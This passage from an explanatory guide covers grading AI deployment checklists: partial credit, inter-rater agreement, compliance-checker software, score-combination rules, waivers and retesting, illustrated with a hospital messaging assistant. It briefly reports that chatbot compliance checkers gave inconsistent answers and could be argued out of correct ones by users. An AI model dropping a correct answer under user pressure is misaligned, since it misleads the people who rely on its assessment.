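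Suppose a model scores 47.3 percent on a test. A report that gives only that figure gets 0. If it adds a 95 percent confidence interval of 42.1 to 52.5 percent, it gets 0.5. If it also states that the figures come from ten runs, it gets 1. A report that mentions the ten runs but gives no interval gets 0, because items on the full-credit list don't normally count towards partial credit. This rule prevents developers from earning partial credit by reporting whichever details are convenient.

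A report earns full credit if it includes the minimum and "all or most" of the further elements, so two graders could still disagree about what counts as most. To limit such disagreements, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, they ask whether a report states that someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether it describes how the developer made the test. Five people then tried a near-final version on two reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

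McCaslin and colleagues included a middle grade to recognise good-faith but incomplete efforts, because they see a meaningful difference between a report that omits everything and one that gives readers some useful information. But they hold that a report needs full marks on all the criteria to provide enough information for independent scrutiny. The middle grade should work the same way in a deployment checklist, giving developers credit for progress without lowering the standard.

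### Grading three reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. All three graders had helped to write STREAM. For most of the tests, two of them worked independently, noting the passages that supported each judgement and writing a short rationale. All three then met to discuss every judgement, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

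Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human-graded tests and those for software-graded tests, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For 16 of the 23, at least one report earned partial or full credit, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. No report met the other seven, even partly. For example, none gave a sample question or stated concretely what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

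These totals describe an imaginary report made from the best parts of all three, and the real reports did worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. By the same measure, the Claude report's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. The denominators differ because Reed and colleagues kept "not applicable" separate from the three grades. If they had counted it as a failure, a report could have lost marks for not describing human graders when the test didn't use any.

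STREAM grades the reporting and not the safety of the model. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a badly designed test, or of an excellent test that shows the model to be dangerous. A low grade doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, but it can mean that readers lack something important. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers couldn't tell how it did against people. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

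The developers have since replaced all three models, and two later studies of AI companies' documentation use other scales. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses percentages to grade what companies promise in their safety policies. One company gets 64 percent for transparency about evaluation results, based on its written commitments rather than what its reports contain.

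*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Its software marks each piece of information a reader would need as present or absent, with no partial grade. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. The typical test had only 10.7 percent of the documentation the software looks for. These figures cover all kinds of tests, so they don't show whether companies' reporting on chemical and biological risks has improved since 2025.

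### Measuring agreement

Reed and colleagues concluded that judgement was unavoidable even with STREAM's detailed rules. A useful way to find out how much the answers depend on who gives them is to have two people assess the same items separately. Suppose two assessors each answer a checklist of 50 items:

| | B: yes | B: partial | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 6 | 0 | 26 |
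| A: partial | 4 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| A: no | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 10 | 50 |

The assessors agree on 20 + 8 + 7 = 35 items, or 70 percent, but they would have agreed on some items by chance. Assessor A says yes to 52 percent of the items and assessor B to 48 percent, so if their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to about 0.52 × 0.48 = 25 percent. The same calculation gives 9.6 percent for partial and 3.6 percent for no, so the total agreement expected by chance is 38.2 percent.

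Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.382) / (1 − 0.382) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two assessors' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Researchers conventionally call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though the boundaries are arbitrary.

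The table shows that the assessors disagree on 15 items, and in every case one answered partial and the other answered yes or no. Agreement rises to 80 percent and kappa to 0.60 if partial counts as no, and to 90 percent and about 0.68 if partial counts as yes. So the assessors agree more often on whether an item meets the minimum than on whether it meets the full condition, which is a problem if approval depends on the full condition.

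Yes and partial are closer together than yes and no, so treating all disagreements alike may be too harsh. A weighted kappa can count a disagreement between neighbouring answers as half an agreement, which gives 0.63 for this table.

Kappa is estimated from a sample, like the hospital's error rates. With 50 items, a 95 percent confidence interval around 0.51 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The increase from 0.51 to 0.60 is therefore weak evidence that a yes/no version of this checklist would be more reliable in general.

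Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two assessors each say yes to 46 of 50 items. They both say yes to 43 and both say no to only one, which is 88 percent agreement. But with so many yeses, chance would produce about 85 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.18. Most items on a deployment checklist may well be yes by the time a verifier sees it, and then a high rate of agreement would matter less than whether the assessors picked out the same exceptions.

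In *Effects of exercise therapy in patients with acute low back pain*, five reviewers who tried out the original AMSTAR agreed on 87 percent of answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 (a version of kappa that allows more than two assessors). In a second trial, three of them agreed completely. It covered only one review, but it suggests that practice and discussion can help. Assessors who agree can still be wrong, and those who have trained together may make the same mistakes.

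### What happened with AMSTAR 2

AMSTAR 2 is a useful comparison for AI checklists because several teams have measured how well its users agree. It has 16 items, some of which allow the answer "partial yes". Shea and colleagues tested it with three pairs of raters on 54 systematic reviews. Of the 50 kappa values for individual items, 46 showed moderate or better agreement. Raters who had helped develop the checklist didn't agree with each other any more than the other raters did, which suggests that outsiders could follow the written guidance.

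Perry and colleagues report agreement for each item using Gwet's coefficient, an alternative to kappa that is less sensitive to lopsided answers and tends to come out higher. The median was 0.61. The five items with a middle grade scored 0.93, 0.66, 0.97, 0.39 and 0.65, and the eleven yes/no items ranged from 0.19 to 0.84, with a median of 0.55. The generally higher scores for the five items may not mean that a middle grade improves agreement, because the researchers counted near misses on those items as partial agreement, which raises the figures. The 0.97 is for an item that asks whether a review's authors listed and justified the studies they excluded. Assessors rarely needed the middle grade for that item, since the agreed answer was no for 28 of the 31 reviews.

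The items where raters did use the middle grade are more informative. On an item about the literature search, the agreed answer was "partial yes" for about half the reviews, and agreement was still 0.66. On an item about whether the review described the included studies "in adequate detail", the agreed answer was "partial yes" for about a third, and agreement was only 0.39. The wording may explain some of the difference, because people can reasonably disagree about what is adequate.

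On three of the yes/no items, the raters sometimes wanted to answer "partially yes" but couldn't. Agreement on those items was 0.52, 0.19 and 0.34, all among the five lowest figures for the checklist. Without a middle grade, raters had to mark borderline cases yes or no, and they didn't always choose the same answer.

Agreement varies a lot between studies. Perry and colleagues cite earlier work in which four raters' overall verdicts with AMSTAR 2 had a kappa of only 0.30, while reviewers in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* averaged 0.92. Two assessors using the original AMSTAR also agreed well in *External Validation of a Measurement Tool to Assess Systematic Reviews (AMSTAR)*, with a kappa above 0.75 on nine of the eleven items. That study counted every answer other than yes as zero.

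Some of this variation comes from the assessors. Pieper, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers*, had five reviewers assess the same 16 reviews, compared all ten possible pairs, and found that agreement depended on the pair. An organisation therefore can't rely on a published kappa for its checklist and would have to measure agreement among its own assessors.

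### When software gives the answers

Having two people assess every item takes time, which software might save. Many companies and public bodies offer online checkers for the European Union's AI law. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined twelve of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight are questionnaires, and the researchers ran each on six scenarios, from a spam filter to a system that recognises employees' emotions, which produced 48 reports.

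The reports were often vague. On average, 65 percent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13 to 23 percent in collections of scientific text. The comparison is rough, and some hedging is justified because the law depends on facts that the tool doesn't have. But it was often unclear whether a hedge reflected a missing fact or a real qualification in the law. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the conclusion. An assessor who records an inconclusive partial should do much the same.

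Some tools instead gave results that were too definite. One asks whether a system performs real-time biometric identification and classifies the system as prohibited if the user says yes. The prohibition concerns law enforcement in public places, so a single yes/no question can't establish whether it applies. None of the twelve tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent, so a user who misunderstands a term can get a wrong result without warning.

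Chatbots also gave inconsistent answers. Given the same prompt, one checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited using GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk using GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker gave a better answer after the user objected, but a user could also argue a chatbot out of a correct answer this way. Tao and colleagues warn that these tools can create a false sense of compliance and recommend them only for initial orientation.

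Software does better in a comparison with lawyers, though the result needs careful interpretation. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to compare a developer's documentation with several laws. Three legal experts and the system each scored 324 pairs, each made up of a section of documentation and an article of a law. They rated from 0 to 5 how relevant the section was to the article and how badly it violated it. The experts took 8.7 hours on average. The system can check an AI system against five laws in under two minutes for about $3.

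The experts agreed only moderately with one another. Their intraclass correlation, a counterpart of kappa for numerical scores, was 0.59 for violations and 0.64 for relevance. PASTA's violation scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts' median and were within one point of it in 94 percent of cases. For relevance, the correlation was 0.76, and 87 percent of scores were within one point.

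The 94 percent is not very impressive, because most of the pairs involved little or no violation and a program that always answered zero might have come close to it. PASTA also tended to underrate the severe violations. For a deployment decision, underrating is the more dangerous error, because a serious problem could get a score that looks like a partial, though Yang and colleagues describe it as caution.

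The system in *ChildAI-Gov* (Sigalapalli, Liang and Crivellaro, 2026) comes closest to automating yes, partial and no. It reads the privacy and AI policies of education products and grades them as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with guidance on children's rights. It graded none of 57 policies as compliant, 24 as partially compliant and 33 as non-compliant. The grades depended heavily on whether the model was given the relevant rules. A language model without them passed nearly half of the policies.

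Sigalapalli and colleagues also combine two scores, one from the language model and one from a program that looks for keywords. The two correlate only weakly (0.25). For one policy, the keyword program gave transparency 6 out of 10 because the expected vocabulary was there, while the language model gave it 1 because a child would not understand the explanations. A human reader would want to see both scores, since the combined score of 3 suggests a mediocre explanation and hides the disagreement.

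These studies used models that are now out of date. Newer ones would probably read documents more accurately, but they would still depend on what the developer wrote. If the hospital's documentation said that staff had rehearsed the fallback procedure when they hadn't, a language model with access only to the documentation couldn't detect the error. Software seems more useful as a second assessor, with a person checking the items where its answers differ from the first assessor's.

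### Is the middle grade worth having?

The main argument for yes/no answers is that they leave less room for disagreement and wishful thinking. Assessors can use "partial" to avoid failing an item. It can also hide that an item asks two questions. The hospital could split C5 into "Have staff written a fallback procedure?" and "Have they rehearsed it?", and the answers would be yes to the first and no to the second.

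The main argument against yes/no scales is that they lose information. Without a middle grade, C2, C3 and C5 would all be no, just like C6, although the hospital has done substantial work on the first three and has produced nothing for C6. Experience with AMSTAR 2 also suggests that people don't necessarily agree more when they have fewer options.

An item with a written minimum combines two yes/no questions, whether the evidence shows the minimum and whether it shows the full condition. For C2, the questions are whether the upper bound is below 2 percent and whether it is below 1 percent. An organisation learns the same thing whether it prints them as one item with three possible answers or as two yes/no items. Splitting the item makes the checklist longer, though, and adds easy questions that the system is likely to pass, which inflates its score if someone later counts the yeses.

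On balance, a middle grade is worth having on an item if someone has written down the minimum before the test and the assessor records which kind of partial it is. Items without a sensible minimum, such as C4, should stay yes/no. If assessors keep disagreeing about an item, the organisation should probably rewrite it, because adding or removing a grade won't make a phrase like "adequate detail" clearer.

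## How do the answers add up to a decision?

The hospital's checklist ended with two yeses, three partials and a no. The decision to deploy the assistant depends on how the hospital combines these answers, and rules that all look reasonable give opposite results.

### Four rules for the same answers

Let xᵢ be the score for item i, which is 1 for yes, 0.5 for partial and 0 for no. Let wᵢ be the item's weight and T be a pass mark, here 50 percent.

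| Rule | Deploy if | Result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | xᵢ = 1 for every item | Don't deploy: four items fall short |
| Gates | xᵢ = 1 for every item in a chosen set | Don't deploy if the set is C1 and C2, because C2 is partial |
| Lowest section | min(points earned ÷ points available, for each section) ≥ T | Depends on how the hospital divides the list |
| Sum | Σwᵢxᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ ≥ T | Deploy: 3.5 ÷ 6 = 58% with equal weights |

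The all-yes rule is the easiest to explain, but it treats every item as equally essential. An unrehearsed fallback procedure would delay the assistant's deployment just as wrong doses would. The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the list grows, which tempts people to delete items or answer them generously. If each of 50 items independently had a 98 percent chance of a yes, all 50 would be yes only about 36 percent of the time.

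Gates avoid this by requiring a yes only on the items that matter most. If gates are the only rule, though, the other items don't affect the decision. If C1 and C2 were the only gates and both were yes, the hospital could launch the assistant without logs, a fallback procedure or a notice to patients. It makes sense to require at least a partial on the remaining items, in which case C6 would also block the launch.

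The result of the lowest-section rule depends on how the checklist is divided into sections. Suppose the hospital puts C1 to C3 in a section on testing and C4 to C6 in a section on running the service. The first section earns 2 of 3 points and the second earns 1.5 of 3, so the result is 50 percent and the assistant just passes. If C6 had its own section, on openness with patients, the result would be 0 percent.

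The sum has a similar problem with weights. If the hospital gives C1 and C2 triple weight, the assistant's score rises from 58 to 65 percent. If it gives C6 triple weight instead, the score falls to 44 percent and the assistant fails. Someone who already knows the answers can therefore pick weights that produce the result they want. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial paperwork, recommends publishing the weights before the evaluation and checking afterward whether other plausible weights would change the result. It also recommends treating the total as a secondary summary, alongside the individual scores and the gates.

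The choice of weights can greatly change a combined score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines a model's safety score with its capability, because a more capable model could do more damage. The user sets the weight of capability on the dashboard. By the paper's formula, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 90 if capability has no weight, 60 if the two count equally and 40 if only capability counts. An adjustable weight is useful for exploring the evidence, but not for deciding on a release.

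### When strength can make up for weakness

Decision theorists call a rule compensatory if a good result on one criterion can offset a bad result on another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that under a non-compensatory rule, a poor result on any critical criterion limits the overall outcome. Sums are compensatory, gates are non-compensatory, and the lowest-section rule is a mixture, since items can make up for each other within a section but not across sections.

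A strength can reasonably compensate for a weakness when it reduces the harm that weakness causes. Suppose 1.6 percent of the assistant's drafts that state a dose state a wrong one, but nurses catch three-quarters of those errors. Then 0.4 percent of the replies that give patients a dose give a wrong one. To take account of the nurses' checks, the hospital would do better to set one condition on the replies patients receive than to add up separate scores for the assistant and the nurses. It is also reasonable to trade off conveniences that affect the same people, such as the speed of a reply and the elegance of its wording.

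In other cases, good performance in one area doesn't remove a harm in another. A complete log doesn't help a patient whose chest pain the assistant overlooked, and excellent results in English don't help a patient who writes in Polish. Legal duties can't be traded off either, unless the law allows it.

One compromise is to multiply scores instead of adding them. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a readiness index for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The index covers the agent's behaviour, the information it works with, its compliance with rules and the organisation's control over it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. With equal weights, it is the geometric mean of the four:

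index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 20 have an ordinary average of 72.5 but a geometric mean of 62. The geometric mean penalizes the weak area more, but 62 might still be a pass. Bousetouane, who works for the company that makes the index, therefore adds "hard blocks". If the agent has a critical safety failure, for example, or evidence for a required area is missing, the final score is capped just below the mark for a conditional release.

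A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the formula replaces very low scores with a small floor. If the hospital applied the formula to its six items, the index would depend on that floor because the answer to C6 is no. A floor of 1 gives an index of 33, and a floor of 0.1 gives 22. Few people reading the final number would suspect that the choice of floor had changed it by a third.

Canada's government has another way to limit how far safeguards can offset risk. Federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for automated decision systems. It assigns up to 169 points for risk and up to 77 for measures that reduce risk. If a project earns at least 80 percent of the risk-reduction points, its risk score falls by 15 percent. Otherwise the score doesn't change. A project with 130 risk points has 77 percent of the maximum,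 which puts it in the highest of four impact levels. It drops to the second-highest level if it earns 62 risk-reduction points, but not if it earns 61. A project with all 169 risk points stays in the highest level whatever its safeguards.

The impact level determines which safeguards a department must adopt, not whether it may deploy the system. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to select the option with the lowest score. This seems unwise, because for a question about risk it means assuming the least risk.

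When a scheme combines gates with a score, the gates may determine most of the outcomes. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates agents on evidence from their code repositories. The safety gate held back 20 of the repositories and the score held back only one, partly because evidence was missing. According to its documentation, one agent ran code in an isolated environment, but the files the assessors had didn't include the code that would show this. An agent may therefore fail a gate only because nobody has shown that it has the safeguard.

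There is little evidence about whether gates or weighted totals lead to better decisions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well workers use AI, found that the studies it covered didn't compare the two for placing workers. For now, the case for gates rests mainly on the argument that some harms can't be offset.

### Why half a point is only a convention

Yes is better than partial, and partial is better than no, but the definitions don't show that partial lies halfway between the other two. If no scores 0 and yes scores 1, scoring partial at 0.2 or 0.8 would preserve the order as well as 0.5 does.

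The choice can change which system looks better. Suppose two rival suppliers offer assistants that the hospital assesses on the same six items:

| Assistant | Yes | Partial | No | Points if partial = 0.2 | Points if partial = 0.5 | Points if partial = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Rival A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rival B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

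At 0.5, the hospital's assistant ranks above A and below B. At 0.2 it falls below A, and at 0.8 it rises above B, although none of the assistants has changed. With a pass mark of 3 points, it fails at 0.2 and passes at the other two values.

Even so, half a point for a partial answer is a popular convention. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Impairment and Quality of Life*, two reviewers graded medical studies on 14 questions, with 2 points for yes, 1 for partial and 0 for no, and divided the total by the maximum. They used 0.70 as the threshold for adequate quality because earlier reviews had done so. The hospital's 58 percent would fail by that standard, but the threshold is also a convention. The reviewers used the scores to interpret studies and didn't exclude any because of them, which is much less demanding than using scores to decide whether to deploy a system.

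Another group of health researchers stopped adding up the criteria that a study met because they came to think the sum could mislead, as they explain in *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool*. They now report only the answers. Their items weren't independent, since a study that doesn't follow a group of people over time can't have a follow-up rate. The items might also deserve different weights, so a study with 6 points wasn't necessarily twice as good as one with 3. The hospital's items overlap too, because the gaps in C3 limit what the yes for C1 covers.

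Answers can be graded without turning them into numbers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of advanced AI, and each grade requires a specific combination of facts. For example, the second-highest grade for incident reporting requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of authorities handling a real incident. A country that lacks any one of these can't make up for it with other activity. The all-yes and gate rules also have the advantage of not needing numbers. They depend only on whether an answer is yes, so the value assigned to a partial answer doesn't affect the result.

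### Google's ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), an early method from Google for scoring readiness, lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems, seven each on data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. Among other things, the tests check whether the data pipeline protects privacy, whether staff can quickly return to an earlier version of the model, and whether prediction quality has fallen since launch.

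A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented results, and a full point for a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. Each section's points add up to at most 7, and the lowest section total is the score:

score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

A system with totals of 6, 5, 6 and 1.5 gets 1.5, although it has 18.5 of the 28 points. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four areas important. (A rating scheme from Carnegie Mellon University also lets the weakest stage set the rating.) They interpret the scores as follows:

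| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a working product |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious gaps |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at the basics; may need more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested; more automation may be possible |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for critical systems |
| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

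Because a test run by hand earns half a point, a team that runs all 28 tests manually gets 3.5 in every section. That puts it in the band for strong automated testing even though it has automated nothing. Teams also earn points for running a test whether or not the system passes, though Breck and colleagues expect them to fix the problems they find.

Every test is worth the same, because priorities differ between teams. Breck and colleagues write that adding any test will therefore raise the score, but under the minimum rule only a test in the weakest section can. They acknowledge that the rule hides some of the work people do, which might affect whether teams adopt it.

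They then interviewed 36 teams at Google. No test was used by more than 80 percent of the teams, although most tests were used to some extent by at least half. One of the least common tests checks that the software computes its inputs the same way in training and in live use. Such mismatches had caused problems for many teams, but the test is difficult to build. Teams tended to adopt a test when their existing tools made it easy. One team without such tools had tried releasing a model gradually and found it so painful that they vowed never to do it again.

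Some of the most useful results came from the questions rather than the score. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that prepared its model's inputs. Another realised it couldn't detect poor predictions confined to a single country. A speech team was confident its system couldn't be biased, since it dealt only with sound waves. When the interviewers asked how well the system handled African American Vernacular English, the team agreed after a long pause that it had work to do.

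The interviews covered one company and relied on what teams said about themselves. Breck and colleagues report that the score bands matched other impressions of Google's systems, but don't compare scores with later failures. The rubric also predates today's general-purpose models. It is designed for a team that trains its own model on labelled data and updates it continually, whereas the hospital buys a model and can't inspect its training. None of the 28 tests covers invented facts or malicious instructions hidden in a message. The minimum rule would still work with a newer set of tests.

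### Rounding up and setting floors

The 2023 *Checklist for AI Deployment* from USAID, the US government's foreign-aid agency, is much more lenient about partly met items. It asks governments 30 one-point questions, in six groups of five, and takes about 15 minutes. Some questions have sub-questions, and answering yes to half of them earns the full point.

With this rounding, a government can earn the point for "Data Quality is ensured" without ever testing its data for bias. The item's four sub-questions cover testing datasets for bias, analysing data by gender, establishing accountability for the system, and publishing datasets on an open portal, and the last two are enough to earn the point. Across the whole list, a government could answer no to 11 of 24 sub-questions and still score 30 out of 30. The same rounding would turn the hospital's three partials into yeses and raise its score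 from 58 to 83 percent.

USAID's checklist is meant for the start of a project, and USAID doesn't present the total as permission to deploy. A score below 5 in any group should prompt the team to reconsider the idea or its design. This threshold is fairly strict, but because of the rounding, a project can get a full score despite gaps that should prompt reconsideration.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, take the opposite approach in a proposal for authorising robots. In their invented example, an independent body scores a robot that delivers meals in a care home on eight dimensions, with double weight for safety and for how well it can explain its decisions. The robot gets 920 for safety and 870 for explanation, and the weighted mean of all eight scores is 857. But its score for generalisation (how well it copes with unfamiliar situations) is 720, below the floor of 750 for that dimension.

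The shortfall blocks full authorisation, whatever the mean. A robot with only 300 for generalisation would still have a mean of 815, so the mean is a poor guide to whether any one dimension is acceptable. Eide and Holt call the result "conditional" and still let the care home use the robot under closer supervision while it gathers evidence. To move to greater autonomy, the robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. It also needs to reach 750 at its next assessment.

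All these numbers are illustrative. Only safety and explanation currently have compulsory minimums, and a reviewing body that wants others must publish them before the assessment. The threshold for interventions is also statistically weak, because a system with one intervention in 400 hours could have a true rate as high as about 1.2 per 100 hours at 95 percent confidence, nearly five times the limit.

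### When the rule gives a no

Newer schemes for agents often include a conditional result. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that passes at least 95 percent of simulated tests can go live, one below 80 percent can't, and anything in between needs approval from an authorised person. *AgentAssay* (2026) likewise sends inconclusive results to a human reviewer, on the grounds that teams may accept some uncertainty if someone is watching. Human review is sensible as long as the reviewer has time to examine the results and the authority to refuse deployment.

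Who can alter the rule also matters. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) lets a team decide whether failing a measure should block a release, trigger a review or only appear in the report. But failures on a fixed list, such as exposing personal data, block the release whatever the team chose. An organisation that lets departments adapt their checklists could keep a similar fixed list.

Officials sometimes want to deploy a system that has failed. The US government allows exceptions to its rules on high-impact AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, says an agency must either follow the minimum risk practices or ask its chief AI officer for a waiver. The officer can grant a waiver if meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or impede critical operations,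 and can later revoke it, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must publish their waivers with a justification.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the underlying memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to get an independent review of a high-impact use before an official accepts the risk. If an agency can't adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the system.

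The General Services Administration's *AI compliance plan* (2025), written under an earlier version of the rules, describes how one agency handles waivers. Staff send a formal waiver request with a risk assessment to the agency's AI board. If the board and the chief AI officer both approve it, the agency reports the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and tracks it. The process still requires judgement. In an interview with Federal News Network about the earlier rules, Amos Toh called the criteria for exemptions highly subjective and worried that law-enforcement agencies would use them too freely.

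The hospital could use a simpler version. Suppose it has fixed everything except the rehearsal for C5 when a flu outbreak overwhelms its phone lines. The medical director wants to launch the assistant immediately. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and answer | C5, partial |
| Rule overridden | Every item must be yes |
| Reason | Patients are waiting more than an hour on the phone |
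| Risk accepted | Staff may respond slowly if the assistant fails |
| Temporary safeguard | One extra nurse on each shift to answer messages by hand |
| Requested by | Head of patient messaging |
| Reviewed by | A safety officer from outside the project, who records any objection |
| Approved by | Medical director |
| Expiry | 14 days; the hospital switches the assistant off if staff haven't rehearsed by then |

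The answer to C5 stays partial. If someone changed it to yes, readers of the record would think a rehearsal had taken place and wouldn't know to arrange one. The hospital should decide in advance which items no one may override, and C1 and C2 are obvious candidates. An official who refuses a system that has passed should record the reason too, since the reason may be a condition missing from the list. If the hospital overrides the same item at every launch, it should either enforce the item or drop it.

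## How does a partial answer become a yes?

An override lets the hospital launch the assistant while C5 is partial, but somebody still has to arrange the rehearsal. A corrective action plan keeps track of that work. It has one row for every partial or no, so the hospital's plan has four. They appear here as columns, to fit the page:

| | C2: wrong doses | C3: languages | C5: fallback | C6: notice |
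|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Upper bound is 1.6%, not below 1% | Two languages untested | No rehearsal | No notice on the website |
| Kind | Partial (inconclusive) | Partial (coverage) | Partial (half implemented) | No |
| Action | Correct the cause of the two errors, then retest | Collect and test messages in both languages | Switch the assistant off for a shift and follow the procedure | Publish the notice in six languages |
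| Owner | Head of patient messaging | Head of interpreting | Senior ward nurse | Web editor |
| Deadline | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Interim restriction | Nurses write every reply that states a dose | Nurses write every reply in those languages | No launch | No launch |
| Evidence needed to close | 473 new drafts with at most one error | Drafts and marks that meet the minimum for each language | Dated record of the shift and any problems | Dated screenshots in each language |
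| Who may close | Safety officer | Safety officer | Safety officer | Safety officer |

The row on closing evidence matters most. If the plan only required the head of patient messaging to "improve dose accuracy", one training session could count as completing it. The interim restriction limits the harm the gap can do until it is closed. People often leave both fields out. Exostar, which sells compliance software to US defence contractors, lists what the contractors' plans must contain: the security control, the responsible party, the planned actions, dates, milestones, the actions taken and the status. A contractor could fill in all of these without stating what result would prove the gap closed.

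### Ways out of partial

An organisation can honestly turn a partial answer into a yes by producing the missing evidence, fixing the system or narrowing the operating conditions. The best option depends on the kind of partial answer.

The test of C2 was inconclusive. The hospital could test more drafts, but examining the two errors takes less work. If the assistant's true error rate is 0.5 percent, the rate the hospital observed, it would have only a 32 percent chance of passing a new test that allows at most one error in 473 drafts. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take a test of roughly 1,900 drafts. In both drafts with errors, the assistant gave a patient's total daily dose as a single dose, so the staff change its instructions to make it quote each dose, with its timing, from the medicines database.

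For C3, the hospital can test the two remaining languages or launch in the four it has tested. Launching in four is honest as long as the hospital enforces the restriction. Software has to recognise messages in the other two languages and pass them to a nurse, and someone has to test that it does. Patients who write those messages, about 6 percent of the total, may wait longer for a reply.

Narrowing can also go wrong if the test results are used to choose what to exclude. The council's housing-benefit assistant got 28 of 400 questions wrong. Suppose 12 of those errors were among 40 questions from self-employed residents. Excluding those residents would raise the score to 344 out of 360, or 95.6 percent, above the 95 percent target. But the council would have chosen that group because the assistant did badly on it, and some of those errors may have been chance errors that will fall in other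 groups in the next test. The narrower service therefore needs its own test on new questions.

It is dishonest to reword the condition after seeing the result, for example by raising C2's limit to 2 percent. Narrowing the launch and rewording the condition can look alike on paper because both change the specification's text, but they can be told apart by checking whether anything changes for patients. Launching in only four languages means that patients who write in the other two never receive an untested draft, whereas after the limit is raised, the same patients still get the same wrong doses.

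Sometimes testing reveals that a condition is badly written. The hospital should then issue a revision with its reasons, get the safety officer to agree, test against it with fresh data and keep the old answer on file.

### Retesting the doses

The hospital can't count the original 400 drafts towards the new answer, because the staff designed the fix around two of them. Rerunning those messages is still useful for checking whether the fix works on the cases that prompted it. But a yes requires testing the assistant on messages that nobody used to adjust it.

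For an upper bound below 1 percent, the new sample can be 299 drafts with no errors or 473 with at most one. The hospital has to choose between them before it starts. It's tempting to begin with 299 and continue to 473 only if an error turns up. But an assistant that states a wrong dose exactly 1 percent of the time then gets two chances to pass. It has a 5.0 percent chance of completing the first 299 without an error. It has a further 2.6 percent chance of making exactly one error in the first 299 and none in the next 174. The total risk of a false pass is 7.6 percent, and it keeps rising if the hospital keeps extending the test:

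| Hospital checks the bound after | Errors allowed at that point | Chance that the 1% assistant has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 299 drafts | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 drafts | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 drafts | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 drafts | 3 | 10.7% |

Each row would be a valid test by itself. But the observed error rate fluctuates as the drafts accumulate, and a hospital that stops only when the bound looks good will stop at a low point. If the hospital kept testing indefinitely, this assistant would eventually pass.

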